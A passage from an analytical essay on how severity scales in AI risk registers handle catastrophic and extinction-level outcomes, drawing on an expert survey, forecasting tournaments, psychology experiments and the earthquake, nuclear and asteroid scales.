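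This problem is separate from the open-ended top level. If the researchers had added a level 6 for disasters that kill more than a billion people, the experts could have distinguished those from disasters that kill a million. But the mean would have counted the larger disaster as only a fifth worse, because 6 is a fifth more than 5. Adding levels helps in estimating expected harm only if the analyst also replaces the level numbers with estimates of how large the harm is at each level.

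The mean also makes the effect of mitigations look more uniform than it is. The mean fell by 0.36 to 0.53 for all 24 risks, but the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, and by less than a third for environmental harm, from about 17% to 12%.

An average of levels is still a reasonable summary of how bad the usual outcome would be. If every level covered the same number of tenfold steps, as on the shipping industry's logarithmic scale, the mean would give a typical order of magnitude. It would also be less sensitive than expected harm to a few experts with extreme views about the worst outcomes. But the mean does not measure expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites ISO 31000, an international standard, as advising organisations to prioritise by likelihood-weighted impact and to spend on mitigation in proportion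 to expected harm.

### Why forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The study reports that forecasts from tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The survey's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times even the higher figure.

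Dividing one figure by the other is not a sound way to estimate what share of the survey's catastrophes would kill 800 million people, which is the information missing from level 5. The division gives about one in 60, or one in 2,150 with the lower tournament figure.

The survey's experts were specialists in AI risk, and each answered only about fields they knew, where they may have been unusually worried. The tournament also included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The tournament's AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while its superforecasters gave 0.38%, so the choice of panel alone can change an answer about eightfold. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasters had not seen the rapid progress since then.

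The questions also differed. The tournament's forecasters estimated the risk from AI as a whole, while the survey's experts considered 24 separate risks. To divide one figure by the other properly, an analyst would need the chance that at least one of those risks causes a catastrophe, which nobody estimated. The tournament counted only deaths, but in the survey a financial loss or the end of privacy was enough to count as a catastrophe. The survey's figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the usual tournament figures are medians.

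The researchers consider another comparison more reassuring, but it has a similar weakness. They say their results agree with estimates from forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. The question they cite, from Metaculus, is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. Its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the survey's, and its threshold for losses is twice as high. The agreement suggests that the experts were not wildly out of line with other forecasters, but it is not evidence about the chance of a million deaths, let alone extinction.

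### What "catastrophic" became in the news

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens by giving a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". The definition, including the $100 billion alternative, comes several paragraphs later. A reader who stops at the opening would take the figure as a 20% chance of millions of deaths, although some of the experts behind it may have been thinking of the cost of cybercrime.

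Axios also presented the five risks with the highest mean severity as the five with the highest chance of catastrophe, so its list included false information but left out misalignment. It added that the chances stayed above 10% with mitigations, but for two of its five risks, competitive dynamics and false information, they fell to 7%. Confusing the two rankings is understandable, because the study's abstract lists the "most severe" risks directly before it says how many risks had a 10% chance of catastrophe.

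Other coverage gave the definition earlier. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* opens with the danger of an "international catastrophe within five years", but explains in the next sentence that this could mean deaths, financial losses or damage to democracy or privacy. It then presents the survey alongside the tournament's 3% chance of extinction this century, as part of a debate about extreme risks. It does not explain that the two figures describe different outcomes, so a reader could easily conclude that AI experts have become much more pessimistic about extinction. PPC Land gave the fullest definition, which covered harm to infrastructure and human rights as well as deaths and financial losses.

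Some of the strong language came from the researchers themselves. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, says that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The study more carefully describes the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, and it uses 10% only as a reference level because small changes to the anchors could move a risk above or below it. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article for business leaders, Burnham likewise quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, as saying that they do not claim these things will definitely happen.

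The researchers also argue that under many safety frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would count as "intolerable". The two frameworks they cite come from American dam safety. Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT group, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's press release. He is clearly right if a catastrophe means a million deaths, since no regulator would license a reactor with a 10% chance of causing that. The case is weaker for a loss of $100 billion. Hurricanes Katrina, Harvey and Ian each did more damage than that between 2005 and 2022, so such losses occur more often than a 10% chance in five years implies. Whether 10% is intolerable therefore depends on which level 5 outcomes the experts had in mind.

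### The case for the survey's design

The researchers had to compare risks as different as biased hiring, pollution from data centres and biological weapons. Separate scales might have described each risk better but would not have allowed comparisons. A scale limited to deaths would have been more precise but would have missed most of the harm from discrimination or loss of privacy. The researchers based their scale on two existing frameworks, one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and acknowledge that covering all 24 risks makes it somewhat imprecise.

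The researchers also had good reason to keep the scale short. Experts already had to judge each risk's severity in two scenarios, how vulnerable seven types of people and organisations and 14 sectors of the economy were to it, and who was responsible for dealing with it. The researchers considered adding a level to close the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, but decided it would not improve precision enough to justify the extra effort for experts. For risks such as toxic content, experts would probably have rarely used a separate level for extinction.

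Asking experts for a full distribution was clearly better than asking for a single score. The expert in MIT FutureTech's example sees a 5% chance of catastrophe, but would probably have given a single rating of 2 or 3, and the results would not have shown that chance. Because experts spread points across the levels instead, anyone can recover the 5%. The researchers have published their data, so an organisation that dislikes the mean can assign its own estimate of size to each level and calculate a new ranking.

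In another question, which did not depend on the severity scale, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization, disinformation, loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities. False information and competitive dynamics were not in the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have cared about things the scale does not capture, or that some risks outside their own fields were on their minds.

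Neither the points nor the list of concerns can distinguish a million deaths from extinction. The researchers could have done so without a longer scale by adding a follow-up question about how likely a risk is to kill more than a billion people if it causes a catastrophe. They could have asked it only about the risks with the highest chance of catastrophe, where a small difference in the answers would change the ranking most.

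## Experiments on reading matrices and judging extinction

A longer severity scale is useful only if people notice the extra distinctions and act on them. Psychologists have studied both, mostly with students and members of the public who judged imaginary cases and had no budget to divide. People compare risks much better when the labels show how far apart the levels are. It is less clear whether this changes their spending priorities.

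### Labels that show the size of each step

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with matrices modelled on the UK's National Risk Register. In the first, 1,426 British adults saw flood risks, labelled A and B, in one of four forms: an ordinary grid, a grid with square cells, a grid whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. Both scales had five levels, and the instructions explained that each level stood for a fivefold increase. Participants did well on simple questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, averaging between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8. They did much worse on questions about the sizes of differences, such as which of two flood schemes had reduced the potential impact more. Average scores on these ranged from 7.2 out of 18 for the square cells and the text to about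 7.8 for the growing cells. Only participants who saw the growing cells scored significantly higher, in the statistical sense, than those who read the text, and the difference was about half a question.

In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, the researchers also varied the numbers on the scales, labelling the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some people and 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 for others. The second set raised the average from 7.6 correct comparisons to 10.4, by far the largest effect in either experiment. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions people could answer by reading the new labels. The numbers also mattered more than the picture. People who read a paragraph of text with the new numbers and a separate key scored 10.9, while those with an ordinary grid and the old numbers scored below 8. Participants who had used risk matrices before improved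 too, from 7.9 to 9.9, though there were fewer than 400 of them.

Readers can also safely multiply the new labels. On a scale with fivefold steps, a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 5 is as large as one with likelihood 3 and impact 4. Multiplying the ordinary labels gives different scores, 10 and 12, while multiplying the new ones gives 3,125 for both risks (5 × 625 and 25 × 125). The drawbacks were small. People who saw the new labels did very slightly worse on the simple questions, and 42% of all participants preferred the familiar numbers, compared with 35% for the new ones.

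However, the label 625 implies that a "catastrophic" flood is five times as bad as a "significant" one, which cannot be true of every flood in a band with no upper limit. If the UK register's fivefold steps continued upwards, the pandemic that kills 840,000 people would be labelled 390,625, and the death of everyone alive about 1.2 billion. Sutherland and colleagues did not test labels that long, and even with shorter ones, participants got about 42% of the comparisons wrong.

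The researchers also asked whether a city should spend its money on lowering a flood risk by one level of likelihood or one level of impact. With fivefold steps between levels, the two options are equally good. In the first experiment, people chose to reduce impact about 55% of the time, and none of the designs changed this preference. All three cases had an impact of 2 or 4, so the answers don't show how much people would pay to make a top-band disaster smaller.

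### How large numbers of deaths lose their force

Readers may understand that one disaster is a thousand times larger than another without feeling that it is anywhere near a thousand times worse. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, has studied this for decades. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, describe an experiment on deaths in wars in which the perceived size of the loss followed the formula

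perceived loss = k × N^β

where N is the number of deaths, k is a constant and β was 0.32. With that exponent, a war that kills nine times as many people seems only about twice as large. (The paper gives "about three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5.)

If the same formula held far beyond the wars in the experiment, the extinction of 8.2 billion people would seem about 18 times as bad as a million deaths, even though it involves 8,200 times as many deaths. This severely understates the difference, but a scale with a ceiling distorts it more by treating the two as equal. The exponent also depended on the presentation. When participants saw the same totals as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, it rose to 0.99, which is almost proportional.

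Fetherstonhaugh and Slovic's own experiments concerned the value of saving lives. In one, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane to refugee camps in Zaire, where it would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.5 out of 8 for a camp of 11,000 people but 4.5 for a camp of 250,000, and would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp. The researchers call the effect "psychophysical numbing".

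Later attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, collected five new samples totalling 4,799 participants. The experiment with the planes replicated twice. Camp size accounted for 55% of the variation in ratings not explained by other factors in the original experiment, and for 62% and 24% in the replications. But an earlier experiment, in which 54 students compared a refugee programme with plans for roads or jobs, did not replicate in any of three attempts. The original students had slightly preferred to save 4,500 people in the smaller camp, while the new participants preferred to save them in the larger one.

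The results may differ because each description in the experiment that replicated gave the percentage of the camp's need that the plane would meet. This rose from 5% to 50% in a small camp and from 5% to only 7% in a large one, which made the smaller proportion hard to ignore. Numbing therefore affects how people value lives in some settings, but not in all.

A register that describes measures by percentages could produce the same mistake. In the invented register from earlier, halving the chance of the pandemic looks far more effective than cutting the chance of extinction by a hundredth, although it prevents far fewer expected deaths. Fetherstonhaugh and Slovic found a partial remedy in a further experiment, where they showed 165 students the annual deaths from three diseases before and after treatment. Most chose to fund the treatment that saved 20,000 of 290,000 people over one that saved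 10,000 of 15,000. An organisation could similarly list the expected deaths that each measure would prevent.

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay on genocide, Slovic argues that statistics of mass murder fail to stir the feelings that lead people to act, so societies need laws and institutions that enforce a response. A severity scale could do this in a modest way if its higher levels came with fixed duties, because officials would then have to act regardless of how the number made them feel.

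### Whether people judge the last step to be the worst

Extinction also rules out any recovery. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how much this matters to people. They adapted the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They lowered the middle death toll from Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

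Most people chose the first gap. The researchers also gave other participants altered versions of the question, and this table shows the share who chose the second gap, between near-extinction and extinction:

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
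| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the Oxford one 196, divided among the versions. The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to draw attention away from immediate suffering. Both raised the share in Britain, but the effect of the sterilisation version in America was too small to be statistically significant.

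The percentages exclude everyone who ranked the three outcomes differently, which was 17% of the British participants who got the original question and 34% of the Oxford students. With them included, the shares who judged the last step the worst are 19% and 24%, so the students were less unusual than they appear in the table.

People can give the majority answer without being confused about large numbers. The first gap involves four times as many deaths as the second, so a person who counts every death equally would choose it, and a person with Slovic's exponent of 0.32 would choose it even more firmly. The experiment can therefore show whether people give extra weight to the loss of the future, but not whether they are numb to the deaths.

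The experiment also doesn't compare a million deaths with billions, which is the comparison that matters most for severity scales. Killing 80% of humanity would mean about 6.6 billion deaths, so both disasters in the experiment are near the very top of a band that starts at a million. Someone who thinks that 80% dead is nearly as bad as extinction could still want several levels between a million deaths and 6.6 billion. The result weakens the case for a special level for extinction alone, at least as a reflection of the public's first reaction, but it doesn't support a scale whose top level starts at a million deaths.

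Participants' first reaction is not settled, since answers changed between versions. A reminder that survivors could rebuild and that extinction would leave no future roughly doubled the share in both countries. Some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, since the text explicitly asked them to remember the long-term consequences. The version with the happy future also changes the facts, describing a world without war, crime or sadness. Its results show that people's answers depend on how good they expect the future to be, but don't show how people would answer after thinking carefully about the future they actually expect. In a separate American sample of 183 people, the average participant expected a future only slightly better than the present, and those who were more hopeful judged extinction to be worse.

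Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people, found through a newsletter and social media groups, who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who got the original question and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 of 28 judged the last step the worst. The sample is tiny, but these answers differ greatly from the public's. If an AI developer draws its risk assessors from this community and its board members from elsewhere, the two groups may disagree about severity even when they agree on every probability and death toll.

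### Better comparisons, unchanged priorities

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) extended this work from judgements of badness to priorities. Between 66% and 70% of the American and Chinese participants thought extinction within about a century would be bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked reducing the risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

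One of their experiments comes close to testing what an extra severity level might do. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become the highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. The contrast with this smaller disaster reduced the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

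They responded much less than the difference in deaths would justify. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would set the threshold for extinction about 8,200 times lower than the one for the city. The city threshold can't exceed 100%, so that person's threshold for extinction would be at most about 0.012%. The median answer for extinction was nearly 800 times that maximum.

The contrast also had no detectable effect on how participants would divide limited resources. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour a current issue such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a further experiment with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probability by size left priorities unchanged, although most trainees learned the method well enough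 to solve the practice problems. The training lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

These results suggest that a new label alone may not change how money is spent. People might have good reasons for their priorities, such as a duty to relieve present suffering or doubt that more spending would prevent extinction, but Coleman and colleagues did not measure those beliefs closely. They also compared preventing extinction with funding public services, while a risk officer has to compare it with preventing other disasters. Someone who would never take money from hospitals to prevent extinction might readily take it from efforts to prevent a disaster that could kill a million people.

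### When severity changes the likelihood rating

A matrix treats likelihood and severity as separate judgements, but people often let one affect the other. Verbal labels make this easier because their meanings are loose. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% chance on average, with wide variation. The lowest level of the UK register ends at 0.2%, one-fiftieth of that average.

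In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), Patt and Schrag report an experiment with science students on the fixed vocabulary that the UN's climate panel uses for probabilities. They concluded that this vocabulary could lead readers to underestimate the chance of the largest impacts. The psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner later found the opposite. Severe events are usually rarer, so readers in such experiments may be judging how common an event is instead of how bad it is. To avoid this problem, Harris and Corner kept the event the same and changed its consequences. Readers gave a higher probability to an "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" rise in sea level if it would make an island disappear than if high cliffs protected the island.

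*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with a total of 363 weather forecasters and scientists from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. Each participant read the numerical probability and likely impact of an event, then clicked a cell in the four-by-four grid that the World Meteorological Organization uses for warnings. In the main study, participants chose higher likelihood levels for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same stated probability. Severity accounted for 17% of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

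In the main study, the effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but absent in Malaysia and the Philippines, while a pilot study had found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. The researchers suggest that some participants may have struggled because the survey was not in their first language. In every country, people who rated an impact as more severe also tended to rate it as more likely. This correlation is weaker evidence because the researchers did not control how severe each person thought the impact was.

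Forecasters may have sensible reasons to give higher likelihoods to more severe events, since a missed warning can lead to more deaths than a false alarm. In a risk register, though, this counts severity twice. It might also partly make up for a severity ceiling, if assessors who cannot record that extinction is worse than a million deaths raise its likelihood instead. Liefgreen and colleagues did not test that, and it would be a poor remedy, because one extra level of likelihood on the UK scale represents a factor of five, while the two death tolls differ by a factor of 8,200.

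### An experiment with a separate extinction band

None of these experiments used a matrix with a separate band for extinction. Sutherland's participants had no category above "catastrophic", Schubert's and Coleman's had no matrix, and the forecasters' highest level was "severe". A direct test would include people who maintain risk registers at AI developers, insurers and government departments, and a sample of the public for comparison.

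Participants would read the same evidence about a dozen risks and then receive one of four risk registers at random. The first would have the usual five levels, with no upper limit on the top one. The second would add levels up to extinction, with labels that show the size of each step. The third would add the same number of levels at the bottom instead, to check whether lengthening the scale has an effect by itself. The fourth would keep the usual five levels but list the expected deaths beside each risk. Participants would then divide a fixed budget among measures with known costs and effects, and the researchers would compare the expected deaths each division prevented with the most the budget could prevent.

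Some of the extinction risks should be so improbable, or so hard to reduce, that the money would do more good elsewhere. Otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by funding every measure labelled "extinction". Participants should also rate the likelihoods themselves, in case a more frightening top level makes them rate extinction as more likely. The main practical difficulty would be finding enough risk officers, since Sutherland's team calculated that it needed more than 1,200 people to detect a small effect. That number could be lower if each officer worked through several registers. If the group with expected deaths listed beside each risk did as well as the group with the longer scale, an organisation could keep its matrix and add a column for expected deaths.

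## Scales that were extended at the top

To rate the most extreme events, seismologists changed the quantity they measured, nuclear regulators kept an open-ended top level, and astronomers gave threats to civilisation their own level from the start. Since 2025, several groups have proposed longer or differently divided scales for AI. These scales separate a million deaths from extinction, but each still groups together some outcomes of very different severity.

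### How earthquake magnitude stopped growing

For much of the twentieth century, seismologists rated large earthquakes by surface-wave magnitude, which they calculated from the height of waves traveling along the ground with crests about 20 seconds apart. The traditional figure for the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 was about 8.3. The Chilean earthquake of 1960, the strongest ever recorded, measured between 8.3 and 8.5. Moment magnitude, the modern measure, gives 7.9 for San Francisco and 9.5 for Chile.

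IRIS, a consortium of American universities that study earthquakes, gives the formula for moment magnitude as

M = (2/3) × (log₁₀(M₀) − 9.1)

Here M₀ is the seismic moment in newton-metres, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and the average distance it moved. Because of the 2/3, each additional point of magnitude multiplies the moment by 10^1.5, or about 32. The two earthquakes are 1.6 points apart, so their moments differ by a factor of 10^2.4, or about 250.

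Both halves of this comparison depend on which study one uses. *A Moment Magnitude Scale* (Hanks and Kanamori, 1979) gives the San Francisco earthquake a moment magnitude of 7.7, which would make the Chilean one about 500 times as large. The US Geological Survey reports that a later study lowered San Francisco's surface-wave magnitude to 7.7 as well. With that figure, the old scale ranks Chile higher, but by as little as 0.6, equivalent to a factor of about eight in size. The tie between the two earthquakes was therefore partly the result of poor data from 1906, though most of the old scale's compression of the difference was real.

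In *The energy release in great earthquakes* (1977), the seismologist Hiroo Kanamori explained that conventional magnitude scales saturate when a fault rupture is longer than the seismic waves used to measure it, which are usually 5 to 50 kilometres long. A longer rupture adds motion mainly at greater wavelengths, which those scales ignore. The 1906 San Francisco rupture was nearly 500 kilometres long and the 1960 Chilean one about 1,000, so both were far past the limit.

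As Hanks and Kanamori point out, the older earthquake magnitude scales were "in principle, unbounded from above", but in practice surface-wave magnitude levelled off at about 8.3 and the scale for local earthquakes near 7. A scale can therefore have a ceiling that nobody designed, because the quantity it measures stops growing while the events get bigger.

Seismologists could repair the scale because seismic moment, a physical quantity, keeps increasing with the size of the earthquake. They can calculate it from very long seismic waves or from the movement of the ground. USGS researchers used survey measurements taken before and after the 1906 earthquake to calculate how far the fault had slipped. Hanks and Kanamori found that the new scale closely matched the old ones at moderate sizes, so seismologists could keep decades of records.

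The change reordered the largest events. Hanks and Kanamori noted that none of California's three "great" historical earthquakes still counted as great, and that at least three dozen earthquakes between 1904 and 1969 had been larger than San Francisco's. According to IRIS, three earthquakes (Chile in 1960, Alaska in 1964 and Sumatra in 2004) released nearly half of the world's total seismic moment between 1906 and 2006. An estimate of that total based on the saturated scale would have missed most of it. Similarly, a register that stops at a million deaths can miss most of the expected harm.

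Earthquakes have a natural size limit. The British Geological Survey's *What is the biggest earthquake that has ever happened?* explains that the magnitude scale is open-ended, but that rock breaks before it can store enough strain for a much larger earthquake. Seismologists therefore needed to extend their scale by only about one point.

### Why the nuclear scale still ends at 7

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as serious as the one below. For releases into the air, level 7 starts at the equivalent of several tens of thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131.

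Only two accidents have reached level 7. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million terabecquerels in 1986. Japanese authorities first estimated the 2011 Fukushima release at 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels, and later at about 770,000. Chernobyl's release was roughly seven to 14 times as large.

Two accidents that differ by a factor of seven could easily share a level on a scale with tenfold steps, even if the scale had no ceiling, so that difference alone is weak evidence of a flaw. The flaw is clearer when each accident is compared with the minimum for level 7. If the level starts at 50,000 terabecquerels, Chernobyl released about 100 times the minimum and Fukushima about 15 times. With two more tenfold levels, Fukushima would be an 8 and Chernobyl would just reach 9.

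Extending the scale would be easy, because the quantity already exists. In 2011 the British geophysicist David Smythe proposed a nuclear magnitude scale modelled on the seismologists' one:

magnitude = log₁₀(20 × R)

where R is the release in terabecquerels. This gives 8.0 for Chernobyl and 7.2 for Fukushima, using the higher Japanese estimate, and it has no top level.

The IAEA has kept its seven levels, probably because it uses the scale to tell the public quickly how serious an event is, and a government that has declared a 7 is already evacuating people and monitoring food. The range of accidents within level 7 is also narrower than its open top suggests, because a reactor cannot release more than it contains. The Chernobyl reactor released about half of its iodine-131 and a third of its caesium-137, so one reactor of that size could not release a hundred times as much, although an accident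 at a site with several reactors and full pools of spent fuel could be worse.

### A level for the end of civilisation

Astronomers adopted the Torino scale in 1999 to describe the danger from asteroids and comets. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of a collision with its energy. Levels 6 and 7 cover possible global catastrophes that astronomers cannot yet confirm or rule out. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen. Level 8 means local destruction, level 9 means regional devastation, and level 10 means a global climatic catastrophe that may threaten civilisation.

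The highest rating so far is a 4, well below the top of the scale. It was given to the asteroid Apophis in December 2004, and further observations soon ruled out the impact. Astronomers could still distinguish local from global destruction in the top levels without a modern example of either. They can calculate an impact's energy from the object's mass and speed, then estimate the damage using old craters and simulations.

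Even so, level 10 has no upper limit. It covers an asteroid somewhat over a kilometre wide, which civilisation might survive. It also covers one like the ten-kilometre object that helped wipe out the dinosaurs, which would have hundreds of times as much energy and could well cause human extinction.

For their own priorities, astronomers use a second measure, the Palermo scale. It compares the chance of a particular impact with the chance that some other object at least as powerful will hit the Earth before then:

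PS = log₁₀(P / (f × T))

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it could happen, and f is the yearly frequency of impacts at least as powerful. Astronomers estimate f as 0.03 × E^−0.8, where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. An object with 1,000 times the energy of another scores 2.4 points higher if both have the same chance of hitting the Earth on the same date, and the score has no upper limit. The people who allocate telescope time use this score, while the public gets a simpler scale with eleven levels.

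Designers of a severity scale for AI have to base it on consequences, using some combination of deaths, financial losses and how permanent the harm is, because they have no physical measure comparable to seismic moment or impact energy.

### Six levels from a product of Fibonacci numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, offers the most detailed of these scales. Its method comes from nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers trace each chain of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of every step. For AI, assessors trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm in society, then assign each outcome one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels.

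The limits between the levels come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Wisakanto and colleagues start at 21 and multiply by the next number each time (34, 55, 89 and so on). The rounded products are the upper ends of the levels, so each also marks the start of the next level:

| Level | Exact product | Deaths at the start | Damage at the start | Damage per death |
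|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | None | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 21 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3, severe | 21 × 34 = 714 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4, devastating | 714 × 55 = 39,270 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5, extreme | 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |

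A million deaths is therefore at level 4 and extinction is at level 6. In the survey of 272 experts, both belonged to the top level.

The steps between levels widen from a factor of about 20 at the bottom to 144 for level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues say this reflects how the effects of AI can cascade from local incidents to global ones, and that they chose the starting number to give practical limits. The first reason is plausible, but it does not explain why they used Fibonacci numbers in particular. Six equal steps, each a factor of about 45, would also run from one death to the whole population, and they would divide the largest disasters, where most of the expected harm may be, more finely.

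The $40 billion threshold for level 4 appears to be missing a zero. The scale equates one death with $10 million at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, close to the US Department of Transportation's figure, but with $1 million at level 4. Using $10 million there too would raise the threshold to $400 billion, which fits the examples better. Wisakanto and colleagues list Hurricane Katrina at level 3, although its damage of about $125 billion is well above $40 billion, and they give $500 billion of losses from an AI system's poor judgement as an example of level 4.

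The column for lost jobs has a plainer error. Level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year, but level 5 starts at 15,000. An assessor using the printed table would therefore rate 20,000 job losses as more severe than 12 million. At the usual ratio of 300 jobs per death, level 5 would start at about a billion.

The low figure at level 6 is easier to defend, because the usual ratio would require $5,000 trillion of damage, roughly ten times the value of everything people own. Damage in dollars has an upper limit, and any harm beyond it has to appear in another column.

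Wisakanto and colleagues also provide other columns, so an outcome can reach level 6 through nuclear war between major powers, the collapse of civilisation or an economy in which most people cannot earn enough to live. One of their examples is an AI system that uses long-term planning to "robustly disempower humanity", which means a permanent loss of human control can reach the top level even if nobody dies.

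### What the six levels still merge

Level 6 has no stated upper limit, so it still includes both 500 million deaths and the extinction of humanity. The formula would end the level at about 117 billion deaths, 14 times the number of people alive. With today's population, the level's highest possible death toll is about 16 times its lowest, the smallest ratio of the six levels. Level 5 runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, a ratio almost nine times as large.

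If every death counts equally and nothing else matters, the open top is no longer the scale's main weakness. But level 6 does not account for whether anyone could recover. The third world war that Wisakanto and colleagues give as an example might leave billions of survivors, yet it has the same rating as an event that leaves none. How much that difference should count is partly a moral question.

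A second table combines severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and it merges some outcomes that the severity scale had separated. Severity levels 5 and 6 both give a 9 when the probability is above 1 in 10. A 10% chance of 3.5 million deaths (350,000 expected deaths) therefore has the same score as the near-certain extinction of 8.2 billion people, although the expected harm differs by a factor of about 23,000. This may not matter much in practice, since any sensible organisation would stop work on a system with a 10% chance of killing millions, but it would matter to a government that had to choose between two such emergencies.

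At lower probabilities the longer scale does help, as the invented register from earlier shows. Risk A was a 2% chance of a loss that ends the firm, B a 0.5% chance of 2 million deaths, and C a 0.2% chance of extinction. Suppose the firm is worth $1 trillion and assessors count the whole loss as damage:

| Risk | Severity level | Likelihood level | Risk level | Place on the old matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
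| A, firm-ending loss | 4 | 7 | 7 | First |
| B, 2 million deaths | 4 | 6 | 6 | Joint second |
| C, extinction | 6 | 6 | 8 | Joint second |

C now comes first. The register would also show the benefit of the safeguard that limits C's toll to 10 million, because the risk level would fall from 8 to 7.

A still ranks above B, although its expected harm is only about a seventh as large. This happens because matrices are coarse, and extra levels at the top cannot fix that. The threshold that appears to be missing a zero can make the ranking worse. If the firm were worth $100 billion, A would still be at severity level 4, with a risk level of 7. With the corrected threshold, A would drop to severity level 3 and tie with B at a risk level of 6. The tie would be more accurate but would still rank A too high.

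The table can also rate a remote risk too highly. Wisakanto and colleagues use a dinosaur-killing asteroid strike in a given year as an example of likelihood level 1, which covers odds between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. A strike that killed everyone would have a risk level of 6, the same as B, although its expected deaths would be only 82 to 820, compared with B's 10,000. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes keeps a remote extinction risk out of the green corner of the matrix, but an assessor could also fill a register with far-fetched scenarios that score as highly as a fairly likely pandemic.

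The likelihood scale has no rating for the four orders of magnitude between level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million, and level 0, which starts at 1 in a trillion. This is an awkward omission in a tool for very rare events, but it has little effect on extinction risks, since a 1 in a billion chance of extinction would mean only about eight expected deaths.

The method also improves on an ordinary register in two ways unrelated to the number of levels. Assessors estimate the likelihood of the specific severity they have chosen, so they should not pair the worst outcome with the probability of any accident. They can also enter one scenario several times, once for each severity it might reach, so a hazard that usually costs money but occasionally kills millions can appear at both levels. However, the final report card takes the highest risk level in each group instead of adding the risks, so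 ten dangers at level 7 in a group look no worse than one.

### The graded scale from Berkeley

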